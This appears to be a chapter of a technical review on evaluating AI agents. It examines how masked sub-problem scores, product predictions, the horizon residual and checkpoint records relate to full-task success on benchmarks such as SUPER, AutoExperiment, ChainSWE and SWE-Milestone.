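### 275,990 items from four papers

AutoExperiment shows how far an item count can drift from the amount of evidence. Kim and colleagues calculate that removing five functions at a time could give 275,990 different items. The functions come from four papers, with 23, 33, 14 and 15 functions each, and all five missing functions must belong to the same paper. The paper with 33 functions alone supplies

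33! / (5! × 28!) = 237,336

of the items, or 86%. More than half of all pairs of items from that paper share at least one missing function. If ρ were 0.3, the formula for unequal groups would put the value of all 275,990 items at fewer than five independent ones.

If every possible item has the same chance of selection, about 86% of the 100 five-function items that Kim and colleagues run will come from that one paper, compared with 39% of the single-function items. The mix of papers therefore changes with the number of missing functions, so a difference in difficulty between that paper and the others could explain part of the fall in scores as more functions go missing. Drawing the same number of items from each paper at every setting would remove this problem. At ρ = 0.3, it would also raise the effective size of a 100-item sample from about 4 to 12.

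### Why easier items still help

Masking's main statistical benefit for SUPER comes from making items easier, and that benefit remains even if ρ is high. When an agent fails nearly every full task, a weaker agent has almost no room to do worse. This *floor effect* makes agents of quite different ability look alike.

On the full tasks, SUPER's nine combinations of agent and model range from 1.1% to 16.3%, and on the sub-problems from 7.0% to 46.1%. Take ReAct-SUPER with two different models, GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x22B:

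| | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8x22B | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tasks | 5.6% | 3.3% | 2.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Sub-problems, ρ = 0.3 | 31.5% | 7.0% | 24.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Sub-problems, ρ = 1 | 31.5% | 7.0% | 24.5 points | 7.9 points |

The standard errors ignore that both models attempted the same items, so a paired analysis would probably make them smaller. On the full tasks, the gap is about one task and could easily be luck. On the sub-problems, it is more than four standard errors at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 1, where the 152 items count as only 45 independent items, the gap is still about three standard errors, so the sub-problems would clearly separate the two models even then.

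The argument for masking is strongest when agents score near zero on the full tasks. The best full-task score on SUPER is now 41%, so its full tasks can distinguish the best agents much better than they could in 2024. Masking would now help more on a harder benchmark such as FrontierCS 2, where none of the 12 agents passed a third of the tasks.

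## Predicting full-task success from sub-problem scores

A benchmark can separate agents well without measuring how often an agent will finish the full task. Multiplying the agent's success rates on the sub-problems is an obvious way to estimate this. On published results, such estimates have been both too high and too low by a factor of two or more.

### From the chain rule to a prediction

For a full task with k stages, let S_i mean that the agent gets stage i right. The chain rule of probability holds for any events at all:

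P(S₁, …, S_k) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(S_k | S₁, …, S_{k−1})

Every factor after the first is the chance of getting one stage right when all the earlier ones are right. A masked sub-problem comes close to measuring this, because the agent starts with the earlier stages already done correctly. If q_i is its success rate on stage i from a prepared state, the *product prediction* for the full task is

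q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

An agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should therefore complete both 72% of the time. The stages don't have to be independent, since each factor already takes the earlier successes into account. The prediction can still be wrong, because rates measured from prepared states equal the factors in the chain rule only under certain conditions:

- The stages cover the task. Together they contain all the work, and no piece of work appears in two of them.
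- The stages lie on one compatible path. Every successful run goes through the same stages in the same order, and the result of each stage fits the start of the next. An agent that stores its data in a different format from the expert's may have done nothing wrong, but its files won't fit the expert's next step.
- The agent does equally well from prepared states and from its own correct work. A long history of its own commands could break this condition, and so could a hidden mistake that the check on an earlier stage missed.

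A cruder version uses one success rate p for all N checks in a task and predicts p^N. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, gives the example 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. Its typical task has 10 to 20 checks and lower pass rates, and it calls near-zero scores there "a mathematical inevitability". That is an overstatement, because the checks in a task aren't independent. In one of the benchmark's examples, three checks test whether the agent created an entry in a customer database, marked it complete and wrote the correct text. An agent that never creates the entry fails all three. If three of the 12 checks always passed or failed together and the rest were independent, an agent that passed each check 95% of the time would pass all 12 about 60% of the time, not 54%.

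### Multiply within each task, then average

Benchmarks usually publish one average over all their sub-problems. Raising that average to a power can give a badly wrong answer even if every condition above holds. Suppose half the tasks have three stages that the agent passes 90% of the time, and half have three stages that it passes 10% of the time. The average rate is 0.5, which predicts 0.5³ = 12.5%. The true full-task score is

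(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%

The chain rule still works for the combined set of tasks, but the factors are different. The agent passes the third stage 50% of the time from prepared states, but 89% of the time when it reaches that stage in a complete run, because almost all the runs that get that far are on easy tasks. The three factors are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, which multiply to 36.5%.

A prediction from the average can also be too high when stages of the same task have different scores. If every task has one stage at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the average is again 0.5 and the predicted score is 25%, but the true score is 9%. A real benchmark also has differences between tasks, which make the prediction too low, so the sign of the error is hard to guess.

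*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends multiplying sub-problem scores within each task before averaging across tasks. Makers of masked benchmarks can do this even with one run per sub-problem. If the runs are separate, the share of source tasks on which the agent passes every sub-problem is an unbiased estimate of the average within-task product. With 45 source tasks, this estimate would be noisy.

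### What the published averages predict

The published averages for SUPER and AutoExperiment allow only the crude calculation. For SUPER, this means raising the sub-problem score to the power 3.38, the average number of sub-problems per source task. For AutoExperiment, it means squaring the score with one function missing to predict the score with two missing.

| Benchmark | Agent or model | Score on single items | Prediction | Observed |
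|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPER | SWE-Agent, GPT-4o | 46.1% | 7.3% | 16.3% |
| SUPER | ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o | 41.6% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| SUPER | ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o mini | 31.5% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| AutoExperiment | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| AutoExperiment | GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| AutoExperiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| AutoExperiment | GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

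The prediction is too low for all nine of SUPER's combinations of agent and model, and too high for all four models on AutoExperiment. These results don't establish that agents recover from their mistakes in SUPER or lose track of their work in AutoExperiment, because neither comparison isolates either effect.

In SUPER, the averaging alone could account for the error. In the made-up division used earlier, 14 source tasks yield one sub-problem each, 16 yield three and 15 yield six. If the agent has a 46.1% chance of solving each item, calculating the prediction task by task raises it from 7% to 18%, mostly because of the tasks with a single item. Correlation within source tasks has a similar effect. If ρ is 0.3 and success rates follow a beta distribution across tasks, an agent that averages 46.1% will pass all the stages of a three-stage task about 20% of the time, compared with 0.461³ ≈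 10% if all tasks are equally hard. Both adjusted predictions are slightly higher than the observed 16.3%.

Two SUPER items can also test the same step. One may mask the installation and another the data loader, but both may end with the agent running the same training script. The product of their scores then counts that step twice, which makes the prediction too low. Other steps are in no mask. The expert code for the 152 items totals about 1,500 lines, and the 45 full solutions total about 2,000, so at least a quarter of the solution code is never masked.

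Partial credit causes another problem, because Bogin and colleagues score the share of requested values that are right. An agent that always gets one of two values right would score 50% on every item without fully solving any, and the product of those scores would have no clear meaning. The full-task scores also include partial credit. SWE-Agent with Mixtral scored 1.1%, which is half a task out of 45, so it didn't fully solve any of them.

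The sub-problems from an average source task together had more than twice the full task's token limit. This should have made the prediction too high, but the prediction is still too low, which suggests that the other distortions are large.

AutoExperiment has different problems. An agent passes an item only if every test experiment gives the right result, and Kim and colleagues test all the experiments that depend on any missing function. The average number of experiments rises from 6.08 with one function missing to 8.69 with two. Every run has the same limits of 50 actions, 30 minutes and one dollar, however many functions are missing. The changing mix of papers may matter too, since the paper with the most functions supplies 54% of the possible pairs of functions.

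The chain rule gives another reason to expect the prediction to be too high. An agent that has to restore functions A and B, and starts with A, must write A while B is still missing. When an item masks only A, the agent can look at B for clues and run the whole program to test its work. The chain rule uses the probability of getting A right without B, which no single-function item measures. Luck could also explain much of the difference between predicted and actual success for any one model.

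### Milestones and better-matched tests

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a product prediction to estimate how likely models were to complete dangerous tasks when successes were too rare to count directly. In their *milestone method*, the agent starts from a prepared state at each of several ordered milestones, and the evaluators multiply the success rates. If a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, it completes the task 1% of the time, and 100 complete runs have a 37% chance of containing no success. Running the agent 100 times at each milestone gives an estimate with about a fifth of the variance of one from 100 complete runs. It takes a similar amount of computation, because each run covers only part of the task.

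Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested such estimates in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which should suit the method. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in order, the true success rate fell inside the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

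The two comparisons use different grading for complete runs, which suggests that the single-path condition is the source of the discrepancy. An agent can reach the right answer while skipping a milestone or completing the milestones out of order, and the product leaves out those successes. Expert-made starting states are probably not the cause, because Højmark and colleagues started the later milestones from states that the model had reached in its own successful runs. Underestimating a dangerous capability is more worrying than overestimating it, since a developer may release a model that is more capable than the estimate suggests.

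*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long series of dependent requests to software services. Its sub-problems match its full tasks more closely than SUPER's do, because it builds single-segment tasks and chains from the same segments. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments on average, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. In pooled results for several models, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84% for chains of two segments, but for chains of 20 the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%.

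The agents may be better at working through chains than the prediction implies, but the grading also differs. A chain's grade depends on the final segment and on the earlier checks that later work needs, so an agent can fail other earlier checks and still pass. A small difference of this kind would be enough to explain the whole gap for GPT-5.5. A rate of 98.4% per segment would predict 72.7% for the chain, so the gap would disappear if about two-thirds of the single-segment failures were on checks that the chain doesn't include.

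In other work, agents fail full tasks even though they can do all the parts. *Imaging-101* (2026) tests agents on reconstructing images from scientific measurements, and grades their plans and individual functions separately from the finished program. Even when Claude Opus 4.6 got both the plan and the functions right, some complete runs failed because data shapes or variable names didn't match between files. But it also succeeded on 3 of the 22 tasks where it had got both wrong, since in the complete run it could notice and correct its errors. Multiplying the plan and function scores would have predicted no successes on those 22 tasks.

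A model may also reason less about each part of a long request. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that models, including Claude Opus 5, made more errors when given several tasks in one prompt than they would if errors on each task were independent, even when they could reliably solve each task separately. They also wrote fewer tokens of reasoning per task. If agents behave the same way on long jobs, they will reason more about a sub-problem given by itself than about the same step in a full task. This is a guess, because the paper tested several tasks in one prompt rather than stages of one job.

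### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose reporting the mismatch between prediction and outcome as a number in its own right. Their *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = ln(P_predicted / P_observed)

The residual is zero when the predicted and actual success rates agree, positive when the agent does worse than predicted, and negative when it does better. In the paper's example, an agent has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when started from a prepared state, so its predicted success rate on the full task is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), meaning the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. If a report gave only the 10%, readers couldn't tell how much of the failure comes from the ordinary accumulation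 of errors.

For m_i independent runs on stage i and m₀ complete runs, the variance of the residual is approximately

Σ (1 − q_i) / (m_i q_i) + (1 − P_observed) / (m₀ P_observed)

With 50 runs at each repair and 50 complete runs, the four stages together contribute 0.02 to the variance of the log ratio of predicted to observed success, and the complete runs contribute 0.18. The standard error is therefore about 0.45 nats, and a 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 10. Extra runs on the sub-problems would hardly narrow this interval, because nine-tenths of the variance comes from the complete runs, which are also the more expensive ones.

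The formula assumes that all the estimates are independent. Peng and colleagues warn that runs on the same tasks usually give correlated estimates, and that this makes the formula understate the variance. Correlation among the stages does have this effect, but correlation between the stages and the complete runs makes the formula overstate the variance, because the variation they share cancels in the ratio. Resampling whole tasks, as Peng and colleagues recommend, accounts for both.

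The residual also splits into one term per stage. If r_i is the agent's success rate on stage i in complete runs that got the earlier stages right, then on a single fixed path

Γ = Σ ln(q_i / r_i)

If the terms for the four repairs were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the agent would fall furthest below its prepared-state rate at the third repair. The cause could still be earlier, such as an untidy but correct first edit that does no harm until the third repair.

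For the same reason, a large residual doesn't prove that long histories confuse the agent. Peng and colleagues discuss a set of very long software tasks. Agents summarised their history partway through 71 of the runs, and none of those runs passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Summarising may have caused the failures, or agents already in trouble may have been more likely to need a summary. Running the same tasks with and without summaries, and keeping everything else fixed, would help separate these explanations.

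Even the sign of the residual can depend on how evaluators make the prediction. For SWE-Agent on SUPER, the residual is −0.80 using the crude product, but about +0.2 using the 20% prediction for three-stage tasks with ρ at 0.3. Peng and colleagues suggest that evaluators fix several reasonable ways of dividing the task before the complete runs, and draw a conclusion only if they all give the same sign. SUPER's published averages do not meet this condition, so they do not support a conclusion about the sign.

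Grading errors can also produce a residual. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at each of four stages, the prediction falls by about 19%. A full-task score that depends on one final check with the same error rate falls by only 5%, so the agent seems to do better than predicted. Few published studies carry out the whole procedure. Of the nine earlier studies that Peng and colleagues compare, none fully combined its stage results into a prediction for the complete task.

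### When the agent fails every attempt

If an agent fails every run at some stage, the product prediction is zero and the residual is undefined. The failures still make high success rates unlikely. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra ten times at each of four milestones on a task called "Implement paper", and neither model passed any milestone without help. From these failures they calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

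An agent in real use may get many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts it could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. They show that this number depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases.

If the agent's true success rate is p at every milestone, which is the worst case for the two bounds below, its chance of failing all 40 test runs is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when p ≈ 0.088, so at 97.5% confidence we can't rule out a success rate of almost 9% per milestone.

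If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can start at B − 3 places, so the chance of success is at most

(B − 3) × p⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record supports the 1% bound for only ten attempts.

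The lower limit is probably more relevant for most software work, because an agent whose training script crashes still has the libraries it installed and the data it downloaded. The difference grows quickly with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million failures and no successes if the agent keeps its progress.

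These bounds assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. The test runs can't show whether this is true. Suppose that the agent happens to find the right approach in 5% of campaigns (series of attempts at the task) and passes every milestone in those, but fails every milestone in the rest. Testing two milestones separately would give a 5% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates predicts a 0.25% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 5%. The bounds also assume that there is no other route to the goal, which the results of Højmark and colleagues give reason to doubt.

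### What step-by-step records add

Full-task scores can't show whether a product prediction failed because the later steps are hard or because the early steps became harder in a longer task. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. The 40% could come from getting the first 24 steps right 80% of the time, as in the shorter tasks, and then passing the second half 50% of the time. It could also come from getting the first 24 steps right only 60% of the time and then passing the second half 67% of the time.

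Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. Whenever success falls as a task gets longer, the final results can always be fitted exactly by assuming that the shared early steps are equally hard at every length. Final results can contradict that assumption in special cases, such as when the longer task has the higher success rate. In other cases, better statistics can't show whether the assumption is true, so evaluators have to record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint they chose in advance.

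Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and computes each new number from the previous one:

x_k = a_k × x_{k−1} + b_k

The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of its 48-step version. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Lengthening the task made the same steps harder. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

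Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The second half of the steps was also harder than the first. If both halves had been equally hard, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the observed rate for all 48 steps was on average 49.5 percentage points below that prediction.

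When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value of x₂₄ and set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its failure rate on each block of six steps was between 1.4% and 4.6%. This implies it would get the whole second half right at least about 83% of the time (0.954⁴ ≈ 0.83). Multiplying the success rates of the two halves, each started from correct values, would therefore have given far too high a prediction for the full task. These are small models on an artificial task with no tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for coding agents.

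Checkpoints also help evaluators interpret low scores on a particular kind of step. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, describes a test of whether an agent can reuse something it obtained earlier in a task. The checkpoints showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which seemed bad at this, had mostly failed to reach the state it was supposed to reuse. A masked sub-problem avoids this difficulty by starting every run at the step being tested. For complete runs, evaluators need to report both how many reached the step and how many passed it. Runs that reach a late step are mostly on easier tasks, so their pass rate is comparable with a sub-problem score only within the same source task.

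Makers of a masked benchmark could run Zhao's test on their own source tasks. For the GaLore job, they could ask an agent to install the code and load ten examples in one set of runs, and to do the whole job in another. They would then check the loaded data at the same point in both sets. If the agent loads the data correctly less often in the full job, multiplying sub-problem scores from the short version will give too high a prediction, however many sub-problems the makers create.

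## Testing what a correct starting point leaves out

A masked sub-problem differs from the same stage of a complete run in more than task length. A prepared state also changes the five things below, and each change spares the agent some work.

| What the prepared state changes | Abilities it leaves unmeasured | Example from the GaLore job |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier work is correct | Checking one's own work, recovering from mistakes | Noticing, before reporting F1, that the data was never cut to ten examples |
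| The goal text names the next step and often the fault | Finding the problem, planning | Working out from an error message that the code expects a graphics card |
| The history is short and has no failed attempts in it | Keeping track of the request and of one's own changes | Still applying all nine settings after thirty commands spent on installation |
| The budget is fresh | Dividing effort between stages | Giving up on a library version while there are still tokens left for training |
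| The finished steps follow the expert's route | Choosing a route, integrating the parts | Saving the shortened dataset where the training script will look for it |

Some of these matter more for one mask than another. In Breakpoint, much of the difficulty was finding the planted error, so a goal text that gives its location can make the item much easier. The first row affects almost every item, because the earlier work is always right and an agent that never checks it scores no worse. Two agents could therefore have the same sub-problem score but differ greatly in how often they catch their own mistakes.

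### Fixing bugs on top of earlier fixes

ChainSWE tests the first row fairly directly. It has 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs, and the fixes in a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Jin and colleagues ran seven models in three configurations. One kept the whole conversation, one summarised it when it grew long, and one had sub-agents read and edit files. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the prepared state and 36.5% from their own state. They fixed fewer from their own state in all 21 combinations, so a few weak models don't explain the drop.

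The results by position help explain the drop. These are averages over the seven models for the chains of three bugs:

| Position in the chain | From the prepared state | From the agent's own state |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| Second bug | 62.8% | 34.9% |
| Third bug | 64.9% | 21.9% |

The two conditions are identical until the agent has changed something, so the scores in the first row should agree, and they do. Agents did slightly better on the later bugs from prepared states, so those bugs aren't harder in themselves. The prepared state may also help the agent because it includes the developers' tests for the earlier bugs as well as their fixes, and an agent can read and run those tests. In the other condition, Jin and colleagues mention adding only the agent's own patches.

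In a third condition, the agent worked from its own state and kept the conversation from the earlier bugs. Success per bug was 36.9%, almost the same as the 36.5% with a fresh conversation. So the state of the code seems to have caused most of the loss, and the agent's memory of its earlier attempts had little effect. GPT-5.5 was an exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8% when it could see its earlier conversation. These histories were fairly short, peaking at about 64,000 tokens in the configuration that kept everything, so the result may not hold for runs many times longer.

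The loss is much smaller if we count complete chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains from prepared states and in 17.0% from their own. The code is mostly in bad shape after the agent has failed to fix a bug, and by then the chain has already failed, so further failures don't affect the chain score. Prepared states gave a fairly good estimate of how often agents would finish a whole chain, but a much worse estimate of how they carry on after a failure. The second estimate matters to anyone who uses an agent to maintain a project, since work on the project continues after a bad fix.

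The size of the per-bug loss is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. An appendix breaks the same results down by the dataset each bug came from. Its own-state averages range from 37.2% to 68.2%, so the overall average can't be the reported 36.5%. Weighting them by the number of chains gives about 57% from prepared states and 49% from the agent's own, a gap of seven or eight points instead of 22. The failure counts also conflict. In the configuration that kept the whole conversation, the rates by position imply about 900 failures on second and third bugs, but the analysis of what went wrong counts 663. Agents do worse from their own state in every breakdown, so that finding seems reliable, but the loss could be anywhere from about 7 to 22 points.

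### Which failures come from the starting state

Of those 663 failures, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same model had solved from the prepared state. Jin and colleagues attribute all of these to errors the agent had accumulated, but one run per condition is too few to support that claim. If an agent solved a certain bug half the time from either state, half of its failures from its own state would be paired with a success from the prepared state by chance. The 48% by itself is therefore not evidence that the state matters, although the difference in success rates is.

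The individual cases are more convincing. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was supposed to repair a Python file, but it only wrote a separate script that reproduced the bug and never edited the file. It could solve the next bug from a prepared state, but when it started from its own unrepaired code, its patch broke tests that had been passing. In another chain, GPT-5.5 changed a file that the developers' fix had left alone. The next bug involved that file, and four tests that had been passing failed. A masked sub-problem would have hidden both mistakes by replacing the agent's first fix with the correct one.

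Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file shared with an earlier bug, the agent had edited too little about nine times as often as too much. "Too little" here means less than the developers did, which isn't always the agent's fault. In a chain from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the agent edited the two files that the bug report named. The developers had also reorganised three others, and a test for the next bug relied on that. A user might well have accepted the agent's first fix as complete. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier reports. Some of the measured loss therefore arises because the agent's fixes differ from the developers', and better checking wouldn't have prevented it.

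### Longer stages in one continuing project

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) compares the two kinds of starting point on larger pieces of work. Deng, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 98 milestones from the release histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a coherent development goal, such as moving to a new version of a database library, and completing one changes 27 files on average. In the isolated setting, the agent starts each milestone from a prepared state. In the continuous setting, it works through a whole project in one environment, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted its prerequisites.

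Agents scored over 80% in isolation and at best 38.03% in continuous runs. Neither figure is the share of milestones completed. Deng and colleagues give each milestone a score that combines recall R and precision P in the same way as F1, where

R = fixed / required

P = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here "required" is the number of tests for the new behaviour, "fixed" is how many of those tests the agent makes pass, and "broken" is the number of previously working tests that now fail. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 38.03% but completed only 8.46% of milestones in those runs. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest completion rate in the continuous setting, at 13.37%.

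This score falls steeply when an agent breaks existing code. The average milestone has 17 tests for new behaviour and more than 6,000 for old behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 but breaks 100 of the others (less than 2%), its precision is 18/118, or about 15%, and its score is 26%. Unless someone repairs the damage, the same 100 failures can also lower the scores of later milestones. A few early mistakes could therefore cause much of the drop from 80% to 38%, even if the agent gets no worse at writing new features. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since agents kept adding new behaviour at a nearly steady rate through the sequence while their precision levelled off.

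The isolated score of over 80% also depends partly on how the benchmark's makers wrote the requests. They let a strong agent attempt each milestone from the prepared state, looked at the tests it failed, and added to the requests any conventions it couldn't have inferred. After several rounds, leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. Agents would probably do worse on milestones whose requests hadn't been revised this way. But the revisions are unlikely to explain most of the gap between isolated and continuous scores. The first round shifted scores by about five points and the second by at most two, while on the scikit-learn project Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% in isolation to 21.1% in the continuous setting.

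It is harder to tell which of the five changes caused the fall, because a continuous run differs from the isolated setting in all of them at once. The agent works from its own code in one long session, its framework shortens the history when it fills up, and the agent has to decide when each milestone is ready to submit. ChainSWE's comparison is smaller but separates the causes better.

The most common mistake also differs between the two benchmarks. For SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the origins of broken tests in Claude Opus 4.6's runs, and it traced about 57% of the recorded events to edits made in the right place but with faulty logic. In ChainSWE, missing edits were the main mistake. One likely reason is that SWE-Milestone's requests average 1,348 words and include much that an ordinary bug report omits. If so, a more detailed request reduces omissions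 even when the agent works from its own state.

Much stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6 have appeared since, so 38% is not a good guide to what current agents can do. The size of the gap may also have changed. In ChainSWE, the models that did well from prepared states did not always lose the least when they worked from their own states. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the better models from prepared states, but working from its own states it lost an average of 39% of its success rate across the configurations.

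### Errors placed in the history

An agent's mistakes can affect its later work by leaving faulty files behind and by staying in the conversation, where the model rereads them at every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of mistakes in the conversation by using a task so simple that there are no files to damage.

The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt. All but the smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them at this task, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

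To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share were wrong. They measured accuracy at a fixed late turn, such as turn 100, so that the history was the same length at every error rate. They counted an answer as correct if the model had properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so carrying an earlier error forward did not by itself make an answer count as wrong.

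The more errors the invented history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduces accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text is more likely to make mistakes after a history full of them. Making the models larger did not fix this, but models that reason before they answer were not affected by earlier mistakes.

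That last finding limits how far the result applies to coding agents, since most current ones reason before acting. They also get feedback that the adding task doesn't provide, such as the error message from a broken import, and an agent that reads the message may recover. But an agent's history can also mislead it in ways that a wrong number can't, for example when it wrote "data limited to ten rows" and the edit had failed. The experiment is good evidence that errors in the history can be harmful in themselves, but it doesn't measure the harm in a real repository. ChainSWE's result with retained conversations suggests that the harm may often be small.

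Makers of masked sub-problems could use their own items to test whether a clean history helps agents. SUPER's makers, for example, could produce a second version of each prefix record, with a few failed commands before each successful one, and leave the files unchanged. If agents do worse with the second version, the clean history was helping them.

### When the prepared state makes the work harder

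A prepared state can also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that starts from the expert's files has to read them to find out where the data loader is and why it was written that way, which it wouldn't have to do if it had written the loader itself. The goal text may not mention the detail the agent needs.

SWE-Milestone found that during much of the first half of a continuous run, agents typically used about 17% fewer turns on a milestone than they did on the same milestone in isolation. Deng and colleagues explain that the agents already knew the code and didn't have to explore it again. Later in the run, this advantage disappeared as the agents spent more turns on debugging. An agent that continues from its own earlier work therefore benefits from knowing the code but suffers from accumulated errors, and comparing success rates shows only the net effect.

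The way a task is divided can also make the parts awkward. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, introduced EvoEval, a set of programming problems that GPT-4 created by altering existing ones. They also split each of 50 short problems from the benchmark HumanEval into two smaller problems. Models that solved an original problem often failed to solve both of the smaller ones. GPT-4 solved 47 of the original problems, but it solved both parts of only 37 of those, or 78.7%. The lowest figure among the eight models was 54.5%.

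Adding up the results for all eight models gives this:

| The original problem | Cases | Both halves solved |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 265 | 176 (66%) |
| Failed | 135 | 59 (44%) |

Success on the whole problem was therefore a surprisingly weak predictor of success on its parts. The second row shows the more familiar pattern, in which dividing a problem makes it solvable.

Xia and colleagues suspect that models had memorised solutions to the originals, which had been public for years, while the halves were new. That seems plausible, and it would make this partly a finding about old benchmarks. The result also partly reflects the need to write two correct programs to solve both halves. If a model got each half right 81% of the time, independently, it would get both right 66% of the time. Unlike masked sub-problems, each half was a separate short function with no surrounding project to learn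 from. The models were also from 2024 or earlier.

Still, the experiment gives reason not to treat a failed sub-problem as proof that the agent lacks an ability it needs for the full task. In the GaLore job, an expert might limit the data by writing a small wrapper around the loader. An agent asked to complete that wrapper could fail because it misreads the expert's design, even if it would have succeeded in a full run by cutting the dataset files to ten rows. SUPER reduces this risk by accepting any code that gives the right result, but can't remove it because the agent still has to work with the expert's finished steps.

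### Changing one condition at a time

If an agent scores 60% on a stage from prepared states and 35% when it reaches that stage in full runs, the difference may come from any of the five changes. The horizon residual for the whole task wouldn't identify the cause either. Peng and colleagues point out that resetting the state, repairing it, clearing the conversation and revealing the goal are different interventions, each of which changes what the score means. The way to separate them is to move from the sub-problem to the full run in small steps:

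| Condition | Files and packages | Conversation | Request | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The expert's | Fresh | Goal text | Fixed for the stage |
| B | The agent's own | Fresh | Goal text | Fixed for the stage |
| C | The agent's own | The agent's own | Goal text | Fixed for the stage |
| D | The agent's own | The agent's own | Full request only | Fixed for the stage |
| E | The agent's own | The agent's own | Full request only | Whatever is left |

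Condition A is close to an ordinary masked sub-problem, except that it leaves out the record of the prefix, and E is the rest of a full run. Each row differs from the one above in one way. The change from A to B shows the effect of the agent's own files, B to C adds the agent's history, C to D removes the goal text, and D to E removes the fresh budget. ChainSWE's three conditions correspond roughly to A, B and C. SciCode's choice between gold and generated code for earlier steps is a version of the change from A to B.

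For the GaLore job, the procedure could go like this:

1. Decide what marks the end of each stage before running anything. The data stage might end when the agent first launches the training script.
2. Run the full task several times. At the end of each stage, save the files, the installed packages, the conversation and the remaining budget.
3. Check every saved state without telling the agent the result, and sort the states into correct and faulty ones.
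4. Restart the agent at the same stage under conditions A to D, several times each, with the same model and tools. Condition E needs no restart, because the original runs supply it.
5. Compare success within each source task first, and only then average over the tasks.

The sorting in step 3 separates two effects that A and B would otherwise mix. If agents do worse from their own correct states than from the expert's, the cause may be clutter or an approach poorly suited to the next stage. If they do worse only from faulty states, they are failing to notice or repair their errors. Some runs will finish the stages in a different order or never reach the stage. The evaluators should count these runs, because silently omitting them would make the agent's own states look better than they are.

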